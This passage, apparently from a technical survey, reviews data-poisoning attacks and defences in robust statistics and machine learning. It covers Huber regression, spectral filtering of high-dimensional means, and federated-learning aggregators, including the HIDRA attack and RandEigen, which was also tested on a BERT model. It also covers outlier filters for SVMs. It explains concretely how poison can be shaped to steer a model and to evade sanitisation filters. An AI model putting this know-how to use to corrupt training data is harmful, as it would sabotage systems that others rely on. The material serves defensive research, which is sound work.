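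The result covers only Huber estimators, and only when the ratio m is large enough. The proof doesn't specify how large, but numerical work by Donoho and Montanari suggests that any m above π/2 is enough. They also give a lower bound on the variance of every M-estimator in this setting, 1/((1 − 1/m)·I). At ε = 10%, the Huber estimator's worst-case variance exceeds this bound by 14% when m = 5 and by 96% when m = 2. At ε = 20% and m = 2, the bound is 4.1, so another estimator might have finite worst-case variance even though Huber's does not.

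### Unbounded variance without bias

This failure differs from Hampel's breakdown, in which bad data move the estimate wherever the contaminator chooses. Bickel's slides show that here, when the predictors are independent and standard normal, the error β̂ − β points in a uniformly random direction, because the contaminated errors are independent of the predictors. Averaging the estimates from many independent data sets would therefore recover the true coefficients, however asymmetric H is. This difference also explains how the threshold at n = 10p can be 61%, above the usual ceiling of one half.

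Beyond the threshold, V is "infinite" in the sense that no finite bound holds for every H at once. For any fixed H with finite variance, V is still finite. When estimating a single centre, Huber's estimator has a bound that holds for every H at each ε below 1, and Huber once considered this a notable advantage over redescending scores.

The distinction between random and systematic error may not matter to someone who wants reliable coefficients from one data set, since a huge error of either kind makes the estimates useless. It matters a great deal to a poisoner with a particular aim, because corrupting the regression errors blindly can ruin a model but cannot move it in a chosen direction.

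### High-leverage points

To steer the model, an attacker needs to link the bad errors to the predictors. Huber regression solves

Σ ψ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β̂)·xᵢ = 0

The cap c limits ψ but not the predictor xᵢ that multiplies it in the estimating equation. With one standard normal predictor, 1,000 clean records can contribute a total of at most about 800c in absolute value. One poisoned record at x = 1,000 can contribute 1,000c, which is enough to set the slope to any value.

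The usual warning sign is high leverage. A record's leverage is xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where xᵢ is its vector of predictors and X is the matrix of all predictors. The average leverage is p/n, and a high-leverage point has unusual predictors that put it well above that average. Some robust methods also down-weight records with distant predictors, which would reduce the influence of the record at 1,000.

But an attacker can do without unusual predictors. Suppose that p = 100, that n is much larger, and that the poisoned predictor vectors are all-positive, as in the earlier attacks on a mean. The attacker sets their responses to imply a coefficient vector shifted by a distance t in the direction where all coordinates are equal. For large t, following the poison costs each clean record an average loss of about 0.80ct, while ignoring it costs each poisoned record about 0.80ct√p. The fit follows the poison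 without limit once

ε > 1/(1 + √p)

which is 9.1% for p = 100. The same holds for least absolute deviations.

Responses that extreme would attract attention, so consider a quieter version. The attacker uses 5% poison and keeps each poisoned response just over c above the fitted value. The coefficient error s then solves

(1 − ε)·s·[2Φ(c/√(1 + s²)) − 1] = 0.80·ε·c·√p

With c = 1.345, direct calculation gives s = 0.80. About 29% of clean residuals are at least as large as the poisoned ones. The poisoned records have about half the average leverage of clean ones, because their coordinates vary less and the poison inflates XᵀX in its own direction. A defender who looked for large residuals or high leverage would therefore be led towards the clean data.

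An attacker who can corrupt only the responses of a random 5% of records does far less damage, causing an error of only 0.07 even after seeing the predictors. Control over the predictors multiplies the error an attacker can cause by roughly √p, and the theory of variance breakdown does not account for this.

### Heavy-tailed predictors

Predictor values far from the rest do no harm by themselves. Several extensions of the proportional theory allow them, provided the errors are independent of the predictors. For example, *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) summarises results in which each observation has its own random scale for its predictors.

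Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, go further and allow predictors with infinite variance. In one version, some records have normally distributed predictors multiplied by a heavy-tailed random factor. The researchers derive their formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

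If both the predictors and the noise have finite variance, the squared error of Huber regression falls like 1/m, where m is the number of observations per parameter. If the noise has finite variance but the predictors do not, the error falls faster. For Cauchy predictors it falls like 1/m², so doubling m cuts the squared error to a quarter instead of a half. A record with extreme predictor values determines the coefficients very precisely if its response is uncorrupted, but its strong influence on the fit also makes it very damaging if its response is poisoned. A rule that discards all such records removes this risk but also loses the added precision.

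Adomaityte and colleagues also find that under heavy-tailed noise, Huber regression is suboptimal at fixed n/p, even with the best possible cap. It also needs a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of |β|² to the objective. The penalty offers some protection against variance breakdown too. If it is heavy enough, it pushes every coefficient close to zero whatever the capped errors do, so the error need not exceed the length of β. The best penalty is harder to choose, because it depends on contamination that the analyst cannot observe.

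### More parameters than observations

Once p exceeds n, an unpenalised fit can match every response exactly, including the poisoned ones. Penalised robust regression avoids this by assuming that only s of the p coefficients differ from zero. It minimises

(1/n) Σ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β) + λ Σ|βⱼ|

where the second term sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators*, study this estimator for smooth losses with a bounded score, and also limit the length of β. The outliers may have any distribution, need not average zero and may depend on the predictors. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Robustness and Tractability for High-Dimensional M-estimators*, state the conditions explicitly. The predictors must be bounded with light tails, n must exceed a constant times s·log p, and λ must grow with the contaminated share. For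 small ε, the error is then at most of the order

A·ε + B·√(s·log p / n)

where A and B do not depend on n, p or the outliers' distribution. With p = 10,000 and s = 10, s·log p is only 92, so a few hundred observations might suffice if the constants are small.

The first term does not grow with p, unlike the error of order ε√p from all-positive poison, because the attacker here cannot alter the predictors. The outliers can depend on the predictors, but all the predictors come from the same well-behaved distribution. The theorem requires the contaminated share to be "small" without giving a number, so a defender cannot use it to determine whether 5% is safe.

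The work also addresses the multiple solutions that redescending scores can produce. One of its main examples is Welsch's loss, whose score t·exp(−αt²/2) is the DPD score for normal errors. If n exceeds a constant times s·(log p)² and the contaminated share is small enough, the objective has a single stationary point, so gradient descent reaches it from any start. With more outliers, this guarantee no longer holds, so contamination can make the estimate harder to compute as well as less accurate.

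*Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Wang, 2022) allows for heavy-tailed noise and an adversary who knows the whole data set and corrupts a share of the responses, but it requires light-tailed predictors. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) permits heavy tails in both predictors and noise, which is a weaker threat than deliberate corruption. Loh warns in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) that outliers in the predictors can make a regression estimator inconsistent even when the clean data are normal. Sparsity does not remove that danger, because an attacker can add records in which one irrelevant predictor is very large and the response moves with it. The false model then needs only one extra coefficient, which the penalty barely discourages.

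## Estimating a high-dimensional mean with poison at ordinary distances

Suppose clean observations have p = 400 independent standard normal coordinates, and an attacker places a share ε = 5% of the data at one point, 20 away from the true mean. Clean points also lie about √400 = 20 from the mean, so the poisoned points are not unusually far out. They could all be at (1, 1, …, 1), where every coordinate has an ordinary value. Yet the poison moves the sample mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1, while sampling error with 10,000 observations would move it by about 0.2.

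The group is visible even though its members are not. In the direction of the poison, the variance is

(1 − ε)·1 + ε(1 − ε)·20² = 0.95 + 19 = 19.95

compared with 1 in clean data. The first term is the spread of the clean points, and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. If the defender projects the data onto this direction, the poison appears at 20, while clean points rarely go beyond 4.

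### Why medians do not help

If the poison lies at (1, 1, …, 1), 5% of the values in every coordinate equal 1. The median of each coordinate rises by 0.066, the same as if the poison were at a million. Over 400 coordinates, these errors combine to 0.066 × √400 = 1.32, which is larger than the error of the mean. For small ε, the total is about 1.25ε√p.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the observations, does not depend on the choice of axes, but it has the same weakness. Each observation pulls the estimate towards itself with a force of 1, whatever its distance. Clean points pull from all sides, so their forces nearly cancel. If the estimate shifts by b, they pull it back with an average force of only about b/√(p + b²). The estimate settles where this balances the poison:

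(1 − ε)·b/√(p + b²) = ε, so b = ε√p/√(1 − 2ε)

In the example, b is 1.05, and neither median does better than the mean, as the earlier lower bound for M-estimators suggested. The DPD estimator whose maximum influence is smallest is also most vulnerable to poison at a distance of about 20. To do better, an estimator has to take into account how the points vary together.

### Spectral filtering

Two papers from 2016 showed how to do this in polynomial time: Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. The filtering method of Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues works as follows, in a common version:

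1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the data, and find the direction in which the variance is greatest. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, take each point's squared distance τ from the mean along that direction, and multiply the point's weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest such value.
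4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

In the example, the first pass finds a variance of 19.95. The poisoned points lie at a distance of 19 from the contaminated mean, so τ is 361 for each of them and they lose all their weight. Clean points have an average τ of 2 and lose about 0.6% of their weight. By direct calculation, the error of the mean falls from 1 to 0.006.

The filter also detects the all-positive poison that distorted the MCD estimate. With p = 100 and ε = 10%, that poison raises the variance to 6.7 in the direction where all coordinates are equal, compared with 0.94 in every other direction. Along the high-variance direction, poisoned points average 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so they barely overlap with the clean ones.

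The method must recompute the direction after each pass because an attacker can spread poison over several directions. A defence called DnC looks for outliers along one direction and never recomputes it. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) describes an attack in which DnC removes only one of the poisoned vectors, and the attacker can make the resulting error as large as they like.

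Lai, Rao and Vempala reduce the dimension instead. They accept the mean in the half of the directions where the variance is low, then repeat the procedure in the other half. *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022) also uses iterative spectral dimension reduction.

If the largest variance is below the threshold, the filter returns the ordinary mean, so filtering can have a relative efficiency of 100% on clean data. The threshold has to allow for chance, because even in clean data the largest sample variance is about (1 + √(p/n))² times the true one. For p = 400, this factor is 1.44 with 10,000 observations and 4 with 400.

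### The error that remains

To move the mean by δ in some direction, a poisoned share ε must lie on average δ/ε from the clean mean in that direction. This adds (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance. If the clean variance is 1 and the attacker can only add points, poison that stays below a threshold λ can therefore move the mean by at most

δ = √(ε(λ − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε))

The formula does not depend on the dimension. Choudhary and colleagues report that theoretical work uses a threshold of 9 times the clean variance, while a practical implementation uses √20 (about 4.5) times. With 5% poison, these thresholds allow errors of 0.65 and 0.43. A threshold of 1.5 times the clean variance would allow an error of 0.17. To cause that error, the poison needs to lie only 3.4 from the mean in one direction. If it has ordinary noise in the other 399 directions, its total distance from the mean is 20.3, close to that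 of a clean point.

The lowest threshold the defender can use depends on what they know about the clean data. If they know only that the variance in every direction is at most 1, the threshold has to be a fixed multiple of that limit, and the error is of order √ε. If the clean data are normal with a known covariance, the threshold can approach 1 as the sample grows.

Even a variance threshold of exactly 1 leaves some error when the attacker can replace points. Deleting the lowest 5% of clean points along a direction moves the mean and reduces the variance, so the attacker can add poison on the other side without exceeding the threshold. By direct calculation, this attacker can move the mean by 0.22 while the variance stays at exactly 1. The deleted points lie about √(2·log(1/ε)) from the mean, so the error for normal data is of order ε√log(1/ε) rather than ε.

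No estimator can remove the error entirely. For normal data, by the earlier argument, contamination can make two normal distributions with different means identical, so the minimum error is 0.066 at ε = 5%. The minimum is larger if we assume only a bound on the variance. Suppose 95% of the observations are 0 and 5% are 4.6. The larger values could be poison, making the true mean 0, or genuine, making the mean 0.23 and the variance 1. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.115 in one of them. The table gives these limits, which are calculated directly and hold for any sample size.

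| Contaminated share ε | Unavoidable error, normal data | Unavoidable error, variance at most 1 | Shift of the mean from poison at distance 20, p = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.115 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.167 | 2.0 |

### The Tukey median

The Tukey median, which generalises the median to higher dimensions, also avoids the factor √p. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth.

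Its worst error on normal data follows from comparing two depths. At the true centre, every hyperplane leaves at least half of the clean data on each side, so the depth is at least (1 − ε)/2. At a distance b from the centre, consider the hyperplane at right angles to the line back to the centre. Its outer side holds a share (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(b)) of clean data and at most ε of poison. The outer point can be as deep as the centre only if

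Φ(b) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε)

For ε = 5%, this limits the error to 0.13 in any dimension, about twice the unavoidable minimum. The limit becomes infinite at ε = 1/3.

The Tukey median is therefore an excellent choice statistically, but computing it exactly is NP-hard when the dimension is part of the input. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the running time of the best known algorithms grows exponentially with the dimension. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this conflict between robustness and fast computation as a long-standing concern in robust statistics. It notes that the minimum volume ellipsoid, a robust estimate of scatter, is also hard to compute, and that heuristics for it work poorly in high dimensions. Filtering is slightly less accurate but needs only means, covariances and eigenvectors.

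### Averaging gradients from untrusted workers

The most common high-dimensional mean in machine learning is the average gradient. At each step of training a neural network, stochastic gradient descent averages vectors that describe how to change every parameter, so the dimension p is the number of parameters. In federated learning, many clients compute these vectors on their own data and send them to a server. A malicious client can send any vector. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, and they call an averaging rule designed to withstand them a robust aggregator.

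A small error in each average can matter because training repeats the averaging many times. Suppose 100 clients send vectors with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction. The average has random noise of 0.1 per step, which accumulates to about 1 over 100 steps. A bias of 0.066 per step, the unavoidable minimum for 5% contamination of normal data, adds up to 6.6 over the same 100 steps if the attacker always pushes in the same direction and nothing corrects it.

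This helps explain why a robust aggregator alone does not guarantee robust training. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites two attacks, published in 2019 and 2020, that bypass standard aggregators. Later methods combine robust aggregation with variance reduction, which makes the honest vectors less noisy. The bias bounds scale with the spread of the honest vectors, so reducing the noise also lowers the bound on the bias an attacker can cause.

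Honest clients can also disagree because their data differ. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, identifies this as a serious problem for robust aggregators. More data at each client would reduce random noise but would not remove this kind of disagreement. One remedy in the framework averages each vector with its nearest neighbours before aggregating.

### The HIDRA attack

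Choudhary and colleagues call an aggregator weak if its error bound grows with √p and strong if it does not. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians are weak, and spectral filtering is strong. They then attacked strong aggregators as implemented in practice.

The difficulty is the size of the covariance matrix. A network with 320,000 parameters, small by current standards, has a covariance matrix with 100 billion entries. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top eigenvector for just 10,000 dimensions takes about 150 seconds on one processor core. Practical implementations therefore split each vector into chunks of 1,000 coordinates, filter each chunk separately and join the results.

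Chunking brings back the factor √p. Each chunk has its own variance threshold, so an attacker can use the full allowance in every chunk. With 20% poison and a threshold of √20 times the clean variance, the formula above gives an error of 0.96 clean standard deviations per chunk. The errors of different chunks are at right angles to each other, so over 320 chunks they combine to 0.96 × √320, or about 17. A filter with the same relative threshold for the whole vector would limit the total error to 0.96.

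The attack, named HIDRA, is meant to stop the model from learning anything useful. It maximises the shift against the honest average while keeping every chunk below its threshold. Choudhary and colleagues tested it on three image-classification data sets with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They divided the data evenly and at random among the clients and trained for 100 rounds, or 400 for CIFAR10. The table shows the loss in accuracy when the server used chunked filtering.

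| Data set | Parameters | Points lost, attacker sees all updates | Points lost, attacker sees only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The filter removed none of the HIDRA vectors, although it stopped earlier attacks almost completely. With No-Regret, another strong aggregator, accuracy fell by the same 87 and 70 points on the first two data sets. With 5% malicious clients, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by 74 points. The measured errors grew with the square root of the dimension, as the theory predicts.

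The reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but noted that it proposed no countermeasures and tested only one type of network. Choudhary and colleagues say that HIDRA isn't meant to be stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect its signature.

### Does high dimension force defenders to use chunks?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computing problem is fundamental. They construct data much like the opening example, with poison at distance √p split between two perpendicular directions. They show that, on such data, the direction of greatest variance can be computed quickly from the output of any strong aggregator, so a fast strong aggregator would also provide a fast way to find that direction.

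This does not prove that either task is slow. The first version of the paper stated that finding the direction takes about p³ operations, but the revised version adds that approximate methods need only about n²p. Power iteration, the standard approximate method, repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the data without forming the covariance matrix. In the constructed data, the second-largest variance is 1 − ε times the largest, so each step multiplies the unwanted component by 1 − ε relative to the wanted one. With ε = 20%, 50 steps shrink it about 70,000-fold, and each step reads the data twice.

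When there are few clients, even finding the exact direction of greatest variance takes little computation. The n × n matrix of inner products between the centred vectors has the same non-zero eigenvalues as their covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, and its top eigenvector gives every projection the filter needs. With 100 clients, this matrix is 100 × 100, however many parameters the network has. Computing it for 320,000 parameters takes about 3 billion multiplications, compared with 3 × 10¹⁶ for a p³ method. So although HIDRA exposes a serious flaw in chunked filtering, its experiments did not require chunking.

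A statistical problem remains even with exact computation. If 100 honest vectors have 320,000 independent coordinates with variance 1, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 3,300 by chance. The threshold then has to be above 3,300, so the poison can shift the mean a lot without exceeding it. A bound stated in terms of the honest sample's variance can therefore be very loose when n is far smaller than p, even if p does not appear in the bound. Real gradients usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the figure of 3,300 is only an illustration.

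### RandEigen, the reply to HIDRA

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen to counter the attack. Its creators include two of the HIDRA researchers, Kolluri and Saxena. RandEigen avoids chunks by projecting the vectors at random onto a number of dimensions proportional to log p and finding the top eigenvector there by power iteration. It removes each vector with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction. It stops when the largest variance no longer changes between passes or when too few vectors remain, rather than by comparing the variance with a threshold.

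With 20% malicious clients using HIDRA, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy without attack, RandEigen | Accuracy under HIDRA, RandEigen | Accuracy under HIDRA, chunked filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% |
| Sentiment analysis with the language model BERT | 92.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% |

On the image tasks, RandEigen took just over two seconds per training step, compared with more than 30 for chunked filtering, and stopped several backdoor and targeted attacks about as well. However, HIDRA exploits a fixed threshold, which RandEigen does not have, so these results do not show how RandEigen would fare against an attacker who adapts to its stopping rule. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that succeed without biasing any single step much.

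The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than the experimental results suggest. It limits the expected error to √20·(2/ε + 2) times the clean standard deviation in the most variable direction, for ε up to 1/12. This bound does not depend on p, but it grows as ε shrinks, although less poison should do less harm. It is 188 standard deviations at ε = 5% and 903 at 1%. If the clean coordinates are independent with equal variance, 5% poison at ordinary distances moves the plain mean by 0.05√p standard deviations. That exceeds 188 only when p is above 14 million, and the image networks in the tests had only about 260,000 parameters.

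The stopping rule also makes RandEigen discard good observations when the data is clean. With 10,000 clean normal observations in 400 dimensions and RandEigen set to expect 5% poison, direct calculation suggests that each pass removes about a fifth of the observations. The largest variance does not settle to the required five digits, so the algorithm continues until it has removed more than a quarter of the data. After two passes about 63% would be left, which gives a relative efficiency of roughly 63%, similar to that of the median in one dimension. At ε = 20%, the level in the main experiments, the limit on removals is 5ε = 100% of the data, so it gives no protection. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when there was no attack.

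### A weaker adversary

The unavoidable errors in the earlier table arise because the attacker can choose any distribution for the poisoned points. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can move points but cannot change their noise. Each clean observation is the true mean plus noise drawn from a distribution D, and a poisoned observation replaces the true mean with any value the attacker chooses but keeps noise drawn from D.

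Under this restriction, the error can go to zero for many distributions as the sample grows. Contamination can no longer make the two normal distributions identical, because that would require poison with zero density on one side of a point, and no mixture of shifted normals has zero density anywhere.

The method uses the characteristic function, which describes a distribution by its frequencies. Every observation is an underlying value plus noise from D, so the characteristic function of the observations is that of D multiplied by that of the underlying values. The defender must know the characteristic function of D, and divides by it to recover that of the underlying values. Since at least 1 − ε of these values equal the true mean, the defender can tell two candidate means apart at any frequency where their characteristic functions differ by clearly more than the poison could account for.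 If the candidates are a distance η apart, the frequency must be about ε/η or more. If the characteristic function of D is tiny there, sampling noise drowns out the difference.

The table shows how many observations are needed to achieve an error of η, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The constant c differs between the two entries in the first row.

| Noise distribution D | Enough observations | Observations needed even when p = 1 |
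|---|---|---|
| Normal | p·exp(c(ε/η)²) | exp(c(ε/η)²) |
| Laplace | p·ε²/η⁴ | (ε/η)^(1/2) |
| Uniform on [−1, 1], p = 1 | 1/η | (ε/η)^(1/6) |

The normal distribution is by far the hardest of the three because its characteristic function falls so quickly. Halving η raises the exponential factor to its fourth power, and increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100 million would reduce the error only by a factor of about √2. For Laplace noise, 16 times as many observations are enough to halve the error, and for uniform noise, twice as many are enough. Sharp edges or peaks in the noise density help because they produce high frequencies. If the characteristic function is zero above some frequency, as it is for a density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², the error cannot go to zero.

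The general algorithm is impractical in high dimensions because it checks a number of directions that grows exponentially with p. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a polynomial-time method already exists for normal noise. They compare their result with another from 2026, whose algorithm runs in time polynomial in the sample size but needs a sample that grows exponentially with p when the noise is normal.

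Mean-shift contamination is realistic when an attacker controls the quantity being measured but not the measurement error, for example by heating a room where an untampered sensor records the temperature. It does not describe an attacker who writes the records directly, such as a malicious client in federated learning, who can send any vector. The poison in the opening example has no noise, and all-positive poison has less than half the clean variance around its own mean in each coordinate, so neither fits this model.

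## Outlier filters for classifiers and the attacks that passed them

A classifier predicts which class an input belongs to, for example whether an email is spam. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a linear classifier computes a score θ·x from the features x and predicts its sign. The support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice in the experiments below, picks the θ that minimizes the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·θ·x), often plus a penalty on the length of θ. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average hinge loss.

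As in Huber regression, the slope of this loss is capped but the features that multiply it are not, so a single point with very large features can ruin the fit. Many defenders therefore use data sanitisation, which means deleting suspicious points before training as usual.

### Spheres and slabs

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse two simple filters. Let μ be the centre of the class that a point's label assigns it to, and μ′ the centre of the other class. A point survives if it satisfies

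sphere: |x − μ| ≤ r
slab: |(x − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s

The sphere limits the total distance from the centre, and the slab limits the distance along the line between the centres.

In high dimensions, the sphere misses even crude attacks. Suppose each class is normal with variance 1 in each of 400 coordinates, and the centres are 6 apart. Clean points lie about 20 from their own centre, and mislabelled points lie about √(400 + 36) = 20.9 from the centre of the class they are labelled as. By direct calculation, a sphere that discards the most distant 5% of clean points keeps about two thirds of the mislabelled ones, while a slab that discards the same share of clean points keeps almost none.

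### A bound on every attack the filter admits

Steinhardt and colleagues bound the damage that any poison could do, whereas testing a filter against known attacks leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter but can only add points. Here and in the other papers in this section, poison is counted relative to clean data, so let q be the number of poisoned points per clean point. "3% poison" is then 2.9% of the combined data, and "30% poison" is 23%.

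The argument starts from the fitted model's loss on fresh data. If the model does not overfit, this is close to its average loss on the clean training points. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the surviving poison can only increase the figure. Training minimises this combined loss, so the result cannot exceed the combined loss of any other θ. Hence, approximately,

worst test loss ≤ min over θ of [average clean loss + q · largest loss of any admitted point]

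The bound also assumes that deleting clean outliers barely changes the fit.

A defender needs only one θ that makes the right-hand side small. For the two classes above, a slab filter that keeps only points within 1.04 either side of each centre discards 30% of clean points. Each centre is 3 from the midpoint, so every remaining point, poisoned or not, lies at least 3 − 1.04 = 1.96 on the correct side. A classifier that requires a margin of 1/3 has zero loss on all of these points and an average loss of 0.0036 on the full clean data. The error rate therefore stays below about 0.4% however much poison is added. If the centres are only 1.2 apart, the same slab admits points up to 0.44 on the wrong side of the midpoint, and this guarantee no longer holds.

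To compute the bound on real data, Steinhardt and colleagues alternate between finding the highest-loss point that the filter admits and adjusting the model to reduce the combined loss. The points they find also form a candidate attack. For convex losses and large data sets, the loss from this attack approaches the bound, so the defender learns that an attacker cannot exceed the bound but can come close to it.

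The filter first used the true class centres, which no real defender knows, with both thresholds set at the 70th percentile of the clean data. A sphere that tight discards nearly a third of the clean sample, and in high dimensions the discarded points are about as informative as those it keeps.

| Data set | Clean training points | Features | Poison added | Result with the true centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
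| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | error certified below 7%; at most 4% in attacks |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | error certified below 10%; at most 4% in attacks |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | an attack raised error from 12% to 23% |

The IMDB attack needed only 750 fake reviews. The Enron spam data, with 5,166 word features, were also much easier to attack than the images. For both text datasets, the bound was well above what the attacks achieved, partly because it does not require word counts to be whole numbers, as they are in real texts.

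Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to high dimension and irrelevant features, which enlarge the region the filter admits without moving the classes apart. The slab restricts points only along the line between the class centres. If a good classifier also gives weight to features off that line, only the sphere limits how far poisoned points can move in those directions. The sphere's radius r grows like √p when every feature adds similar variance. If the part of θ at right angles to the line has length v, a poisoned point can increase its loss by up to v√(r² − h²), where h is its distance from the centre along the line. This bound therefore grows with the dimension even when the useful signal does not.

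### When poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. In this setting, the best attack Steinhardt and colleagues found with 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both data sets as resilient.

The MNIST-1-7 attack put almost all its poison at one location. If the classes are equally large and all the poison joins one of them, it makes up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class and moves the estimated centre 37.5% of the way towards itself. A sphere of radius r around the shifted centre therefore admits poison up to 1.6r from the true centre, compared with only 1.06r at 3% poison. The shift also rotates the slab. This rotation did more of the damage, and the poison ended up far beyond the opposite class. This is the same masking as in the sample of ten measurements,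 and a robust estimate of the centres would reduce it.

### The stronger attacks of 2018

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that all learn from the poisoned data what normal points look like. Two are the sphere and the slab. The others remove points

- with a large loss under a model trained on all the data,
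- far from their nearest neighbours, or
- poorly described by the few directions that explain most of the data (the singular value decomposition, or SVD, filter).

Their attacker tries to maximise the trained model's loss on clean test data, using poison that passes the filter. Solving this exactly takes too much computation because each candidate set of poison requires training a new model, so they approximated it in three ways. The first estimates how the test loss changes as the poisoned points move, and the second builds on the minimax argument above. In the third, the attacker picks a bad model in advance and looks for poison that makes training produce it. All three methods place poisoned points close together.

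With 3% poison, the test errors were:

| Data set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12% | 29% |
| Enron | 3% | 24% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | about 1% | hardly changed |

On Enron, 3% is about 124 emails. Earlier attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed, so stopping such attacks is weak evidence that a filter is secure. The filters withstood attack on MNIST-1-7, consistent with the certificate for that dataset.

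### Why crowded poison looks normal

Copies of a single point are enough to poison one class of a linear SVM. Each poisoned point with a positive hinge loss contributes a term proportional to y·x to the gradient with respect to θ, so replacing all such points in a class with copies of their average leaves the total gradient and the fitted model unchanged. If the original points pass a filter that accepts a convex region, such as a fixed sphere or slab, their average passes too. The attacker can therefore concentrate the poison at one point without weakening the attack, which helps evade detectors that look for isolated points.

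The nearest-neighbour filter shows this most clearly. Among 10,000 clean points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, two points typically lie 14 apart, and by direct calculation even the fifth-nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 11 away. If an attacker adds 300 poisoned points around one location, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, they lie about 1.4 from each other. The filter therefore ranks them as the least suspicious points in the data set and discards clean ones instead.

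The SVD filter fails for a similar reason. Tightly clustered poison creates excess variance in one direction. Spectral filtering uses that variance to detect poison, but the SVD filter includes the direction among those it uses to explain the data, so the poison fits its model perfectly.

Crowding also helps poisoned points pass the loss filter. A single odd point keeps a high loss because it has little effect on the fitted model, but a group of points pulling in the same direction can shift the model enough to fit them. Their losses then fall, as the residuals did in the quiet attack on Huber regression.

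### Keeping only the main cluster

Density-based clustering addresses poison points that are crowded together by testing whether each point is connected to the rest of its class, not only whether it has close neighbours. DBSCAN, the best-known method, uses a radius and a minimum count, and a point is a core point if more than that number of points lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point. The defender keeps the largest cluster in each class and discards everything else, including tight clumps of poison separate from that cluster.

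Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the biggest cluster contains all the clean points and no poisoned ones under three conditions. The clean points must fill a connected region with a smooth boundary, every poisoned point must lie more than a distance δ outside that region, and the sample must be large enough.

The required sample size depends on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than on the number of features. They measure this by the doubling dimension ρ, the smallest number such that 2^ρ balls of half the radius can cover the data in any ball. Points spread evenly over a flat sheet have a ρ of about 2, even if each has a thousand coordinates. If D is the diameter of the clean region, the bound on the sample size contains the factor (D/δ)^(2ρ). For D/δ = 10, this factor is 10,000 at ρ = 2 and 10²⁰ at ρ = 10. They regard the bound as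 too conservative, because a defence can work well without removing every poisoned point.

Experiments by Ding and colleagues support the role of intrinsic dimension. They generated two classes on curved surfaces defined by polynomials and used the polynomials' degree as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension. Raising the degree reduced the accuracy of most defences much more than adding coordinates did. DBSCAN's accuracy was more stable than the other defences' as the poisoned share grew, and DBSCAN also did considerably better on three real data sets under the minimax attack. The loss and nearest-neighbour filters identified the poison very poorly, as the crowding argument predicts.

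The experimental setup favored DBSCAN. The researchers chose the radius so that the largest cluster had exactly as many points as the clean data, which requires knowing how many points are poisoned. Neither of the two attacks they used was designed to evade DBSCAN.

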